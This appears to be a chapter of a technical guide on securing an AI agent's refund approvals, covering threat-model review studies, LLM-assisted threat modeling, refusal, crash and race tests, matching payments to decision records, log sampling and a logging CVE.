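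A framework upgrade can change a default or how the framework stores a paused run. The team should test a refund that pauses under the old version and resumes under the new one, since real refunds will be paused when the upgrade happens. If the upgrade fixes a serious security flaw, it shouldn't wait for a long review. The team can disable large refunds, install the upgrade, and re-enable them once the tests pass.

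Seemingly minor timeout settings often depend on each other. Suppose an approval lasts eight hours, the retry queue resends an unanswered request for a $480 refund until the approval expires, and the payment company keeps a record of each request for 24 hours. The company can recognize every repeat, so it pays the customer only once. A manager then extends approvals to three days because supervisors are missing requests at weekends. If the reply to the first request gets lost, the queue may resend the request on the second day, after the company's record of it has expired. The company then treats the repeat as a new refund and sends another $480.

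Software can help the team notice some of these changes. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* describes a live inventory of an agent's tools, models, capabilities and dependencies. A program could compare today's inventory with the one from the last review and alert the team to a new tool or framework version. The inventory may not include timeouts, so the team should also require a reviewer to approve any change to the files that contain the retry and approval settings.

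## How far can a design review be relied on?

The refund team's reviewers noticed that the recovery worker could pay $480 without a decision, but another team might have missed this in the same proposal. In studies of how many threats people find in a design, even trained teams missed many. These studies usually gave students a system to review and compared their reports with experts' judgments.

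### What reviewers find and miss

Over three years, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students applying STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's system (*A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*). The students had lectures, a catalog of possible threats and about ten days for the task. Mbaka and Tuma gave students much less time in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022). One group examined each part of a diagram separately, and the other examined each exchange between parts.

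| Study | Participants | System | Applicable threats found | Reported threats that were wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 41 students in ten teams | Digital publishing, with no security controls | 36% | 19% | 25 person-hours per team |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 16 students in four teams | The same system with login and authorization controls | 31% | 24% | 74 person-hours per team |
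| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 students, mostly in pairs | Home monitoring | Not measured | 60% by part, 57% by exchange | About 2 hours per pair |

The publishing teams were usually right about the threats they reported, but they missed about two thirds of those that applied. Results varied widely, with one team finding 53 of 55 threats and another finding 8 of 60. Teams that spent longer didn't reliably find more. The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed, so a team's confidence in its own review is weak evidence that the review is complete.

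The share of wrong reports in the home-monitoring experiment was high partly because Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as wrong if the students left out its description. At least one team in each group submitted a long list without the required explanations. In the original experiment, 110 students worked in larger teams for nearly four hours, and about 40% of their reports were wrong.

Both experiments found fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four types. This matters for the shop because letting a worker pay a refund that the agent couldn't is elevation of privilege.

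Diagrams may help less than reviewers expect. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, asked 98 students to separate real threats from invented ones. When the students already had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, adding a data-flow diagram had no significant effect on their accuracy. The experiment did not test how well people find new threats. Still, approvals depend on the order of steps, so the refund team has good reason to show the pause and resume in a sequence diagram too.

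Professionals may do better than students, but these studies don't show by how much. The 36% figure is an average over a long catalog of threats, some much easier to notice than others, so it is not the chance that a reviewer will find a missing approval check.

### Reviews with language models

A language model can read a design in minutes and work through a long list without fatigue. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested their own tool, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5. They gave it diagrams and descriptions of two applications whose developers had deliberately included 70 known vulnerabilities. In its best configuration, the tool identified 65 of these, by describing either the vulnerability itself or the conditions behind it. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from STRIDE without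 a language model, covered 39.

The test didn't measure false alarms or the time an analyst would need to read the output, so a tool that reports hundreds of threats can score well and still be tiring to use.

The result of 65 also combines two runs on the larger application, a bank with 63 vulnerabilities. One run missed nine and the other 11. If the misses had been unrelated, the runs would have had fewer than two in common on average, but they had five. Some vulnerabilities were evidently hard for both runs, so running the same tool again can't replace a different reviewer.

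*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models sped up the work but lacked the depth and reliability of experts. Newer models have since replaced those three, so current tools may do better.

A model trained for security work isn't necessarily a better choice. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight models, in 52 configurations, on classifying threats to 5G mobile networks by STRIDE type. Models adapted to security or telecommunications didn't consistently beat general ones.

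Some researchers also use language models to grade the results. *ThreatForest* (2026) did this, and a judge from a different model family agreed with the graders within one level on 97.6% of ratings. The paper acknowledges that both families could still share a blind spot. The refund team could ask a model to fill in the 42-cell table of entry points and states from the written design, but should complete its own copy first. The designers then need to resolve any cell where the two copies differ.

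### Do these results apply to agent platforms?

Much of an agent platform is ordinary software, including the executor, the decision store and the retry queue, so the students' difficulties with long lists of threats and with privileges would probably affect a review of the refund platform too. The refund platform may be harder to review, because several routes lead to the same payment and whether a payment is allowed depends on what happened before a pause.

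Existing methods also appear to leave out questions specific to agents. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods designed for AI systems to a company's software that uses language-model agents to process customers' emails and write market reports. All three methods identified poisoned data as a threat, and two identified prompt injection. None identified threats from outside suppliers of models and code, or "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a language model too much power to act.

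The study covered one system and didn't establish that its agents had too much power. It therefore shows a gap in the methods' questions but doesn't measure how many flaws the methods would miss. The test of Microsoft's tool also suggests such a gap, because the tool missed all ten vulnerabilities in the bank's AI customer support.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) adds that experts may list threats to agents that no one has systematically tested on a working agent. The finding that reviewers overlook threats probably applies to the refund team, but the percentages don't. None of these studies covered reviews of a tool call that resumes after a pause or tested a table of states and entry points, so they can't show how much the table improves a review.

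### What a review can't see

Even a perfect review covers only the design, and the code may depart from it. The refund team's design requires the database to check and claim an approval in one operation, but a developer might use a library that loads the record, changes it in memory and then saves it. Two workers could then use the same approval, even though the design is correct.

When the publishing students first wrote authorization requirements, they made a related assumption that faulty code wouldn't let anyone get around them. After the STRIDE analysis, they added second layers of protection, such as auditing. A review can lead a team to plan for future coding errors even though it can't reveal them.

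A dependency may also behave in ways its documentation doesn't mention. A team designing a refund agent on Google's ADK in early 2026 could read in the documentation that the framework waits for a confirmation, but not that someone could forge it. The public record of the flaw didn't appear until July.

Configuration can change after release. Suppose the payment system fails one night, and an engineer gives the recovery worker direct access to the payment company so that refunds can continue. If the engineer forgets to remove that access the next morning, the diagram will still show every payment going through the executor. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020) argue in *Security Threat Modeling: Are Data Flow Diagrams Enough?* that data-flow diagrams represent deployment information poorly, so even an updated diagram might not show the change.

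### Tests for the forbidden combinations

Developers can find many of these faults by testing the finished platform. The table has 36 cells in which the executor must refuse a refund. Each needs its own test, because a test that covers only the resume request can't show what the retry queue does.

A refusal test can pass for the wrong reason. If the test refund names an order that doesn't exist, the platform will reject it even if it has no approval check. The team should therefore send the same refund through the same entry point with a valid approval and confirm that it goes out, which is the purpose of the six permitted cells.

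Developers can also remove the executor's check in a test copy and run the 36 tests again. The tests should now fail. If one still passes, something else is stopping the refund, or the test never reaches the executor.

The "approved" column also needs refusal tests, because a stored approval may not be valid for the call. At each entry point, one test should change the amount after approval, another should use an approver from a different shop, and a third should let the approval expire while its state still reads "approved". This adds 18 tests, which software can run in minutes.

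### Tests that interrupt and compete

In a crash test, the team stops the executor at a chosen moment, starts the recovery worker and counts the payments. For an approved $480 refund, the team can write down the expected result before running the test.

| Moment when the executor stops | Correct result after recovery |
|---|---|
| Before it claims the approval | The executor claims the approval and pays once |
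| After the claim, before it sends the payment request | The platform sends the request with the original key, and the company pays once |
| After the company pays, before the reply arrives | The platform repeats the request with the original key, and the company doesn't pay again |
| After the reply arrives, before the platform saves it | The platform recovers the result of the first payment and saves it |

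The test has to check for zero payments as well as two, since a platform that never pays after a crash would otherwise pass. The team should then repeat the tests with a fake payment company that ignores keys. In the last two cases, the platform should look up the payment or refer the case to an employee.

Tests should also crash the platform during refunds that nobody has approved. One useful time to do this is just after the approval endpoint stores a denial and before the platform adds it to the session history. The platform should then recover without making a payment.

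To test simultaneous requests, the team resumes the same approved refund from two processes and checks that the customer receives the money only once. This test may miss a fault under ordinary timing. If the processes overlap at the dangerous moment in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts have only about a 63% chance of exposing it. The team can force the overlap by making both processes wait after they read the approval and then releasing them together. The same method works for testing what happens when a supervisor withdraws an approval while the executor is claiming it.

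The team should rerun the whole suite after every framework upgrade, even if the release notes don't mention approvals. It should also run the suite against managed services on a regular schedule, because a provider can change them without any action by the customer. AWS repaired its AgentCore harness this way, and a provider could introduce a fault the same way.

These tests usually run on a copy of the platform, so they can miss a permission that someone changed only in production. The shop can cover part of this gap by submitting a few unapproved refunds to the live platform each day, for a test order paid with the shop's own card. If a check fails to block one, the money returns to the shop and the team learns of the fault.

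### Matching payments to decisions

After release, the shop can routinely check what happened by matching every gated refund to a decision record and investigating any refund without one. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) advises companies to keep records of tool calls, approvals and decisions that are detailed enough for an investigation.

The comparison should start from the payment company's list of refunds. The executor's log isn't enough, because a worker that bypasses the executor leaves no entry there. For each refund over $100, a program looks up the decision record whose identifier was used as the payment key. It then checks whether that record meets the requirements for a valid decision, using the order, amount and time on the payment company's list.

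Some unmatched refunds will have an innocent explanation, such as a manager issuing an urgent refund on the payment company's site. If the manager notes the reason at the time, an employee can close the case quickly. Any case that nobody can explain should go to the engineers who maintain the executor, since more refunds might be issued the same way.

Matching detects an improper refund only after the shop has paid it. If the supervisor happens to approve every refund, matching also can't reveal that the executor never checks for approvals. The shop therefore still needs the refusal tests.

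### When the log keeps one refund in ten

Suppose the shop makes 10,000 gated refunds in a year, and 12 of them have no decision record. If the shop has a complete log of refunds, it can find all 12 by comparing the log with the decision records.

Complete logs take up space, so a company may keep only a sample. Suppose the shop's log keeps each refund with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that it leaves out all 12 unmatched refunds is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so the shop has about a 72% chance of seeing at least one. On average it sees 1.2 of the 12, so employees could easily mistake a repeated fault for a single accident.

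A sample with no unmatched refunds is also weak evidence that none occurred. Even if there were 28, the log would contain none of them about 5% of the time. The chance of missing them all is higher when the log keeps or drops whole days instead of single refunds. If all 12 refunds went out during one outage, the shop would have a 10% chance of seeing any.

Sampling can also create false alarms. Suppose the shop keeps 10% of its refund entries and, separately, 10% of its decision entries. The log then contains about 1,000 refunds, and roughly 900 of them appear to have no decision, although a supervisor approved nearly all of them. The one or two improper refunds would be very hard to find among those 900. The shop should therefore compare a complete list of refunds with the decision store itself.

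A record can be missing from the decision store. The shop may have restored an old backup. Or it may delete decisions after 90 days while the payment company's list goes back a year, so every refund older than 90 days would look unapproved. If the store numbers its records in order, a gap between D-7730 and D-7732 suggests that a record has disappeared. The investigator can then look for the supervisor's answer in the approval endpoint's log, because until someone finds it, the shop can't tell whether it lost a decision or never had one.

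### The cost of fuller logs

More detailed logs help investigators, but they also put customers' information in another place where people can read it. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-15737* (July 16, 2026) describes this problem in a Python library for building agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. Every time an application called the agent, versions 1.4.8 and 1.5.0 copied the user's full prompt and the agent's complete response into spans, the entries that make up a trace, without filtering or masking anything.

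The spans went to a log in the customer's own AWS account. An employee with permission to read that log could see private conversations, even without access to the application. At the shop, those conversations might include a shopper's address or her medical reason for returning a chair.

OSV's *CVE-2026-15737* (2026) lists a severity of 5.7 (medium), and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15737* (2026) classifies the flaw as CWE-532, exposure of information through log files. AWS fixed it in version 1.5.1 and offered no workaround for older versions. Upgrading doesn't remove what the library has already logged, so AWS also told customers to review their logs and purge sensitive content.

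The shop can match refunds with decisions using only the record identifier, digest, order, amount, approver, times and result. It can keep these fields for every gated refund, store conversation traces separately, let fewer people read them and delete them sooner. If it has to purge the traces, it will still have the evidence that a supervisor approved the payment.
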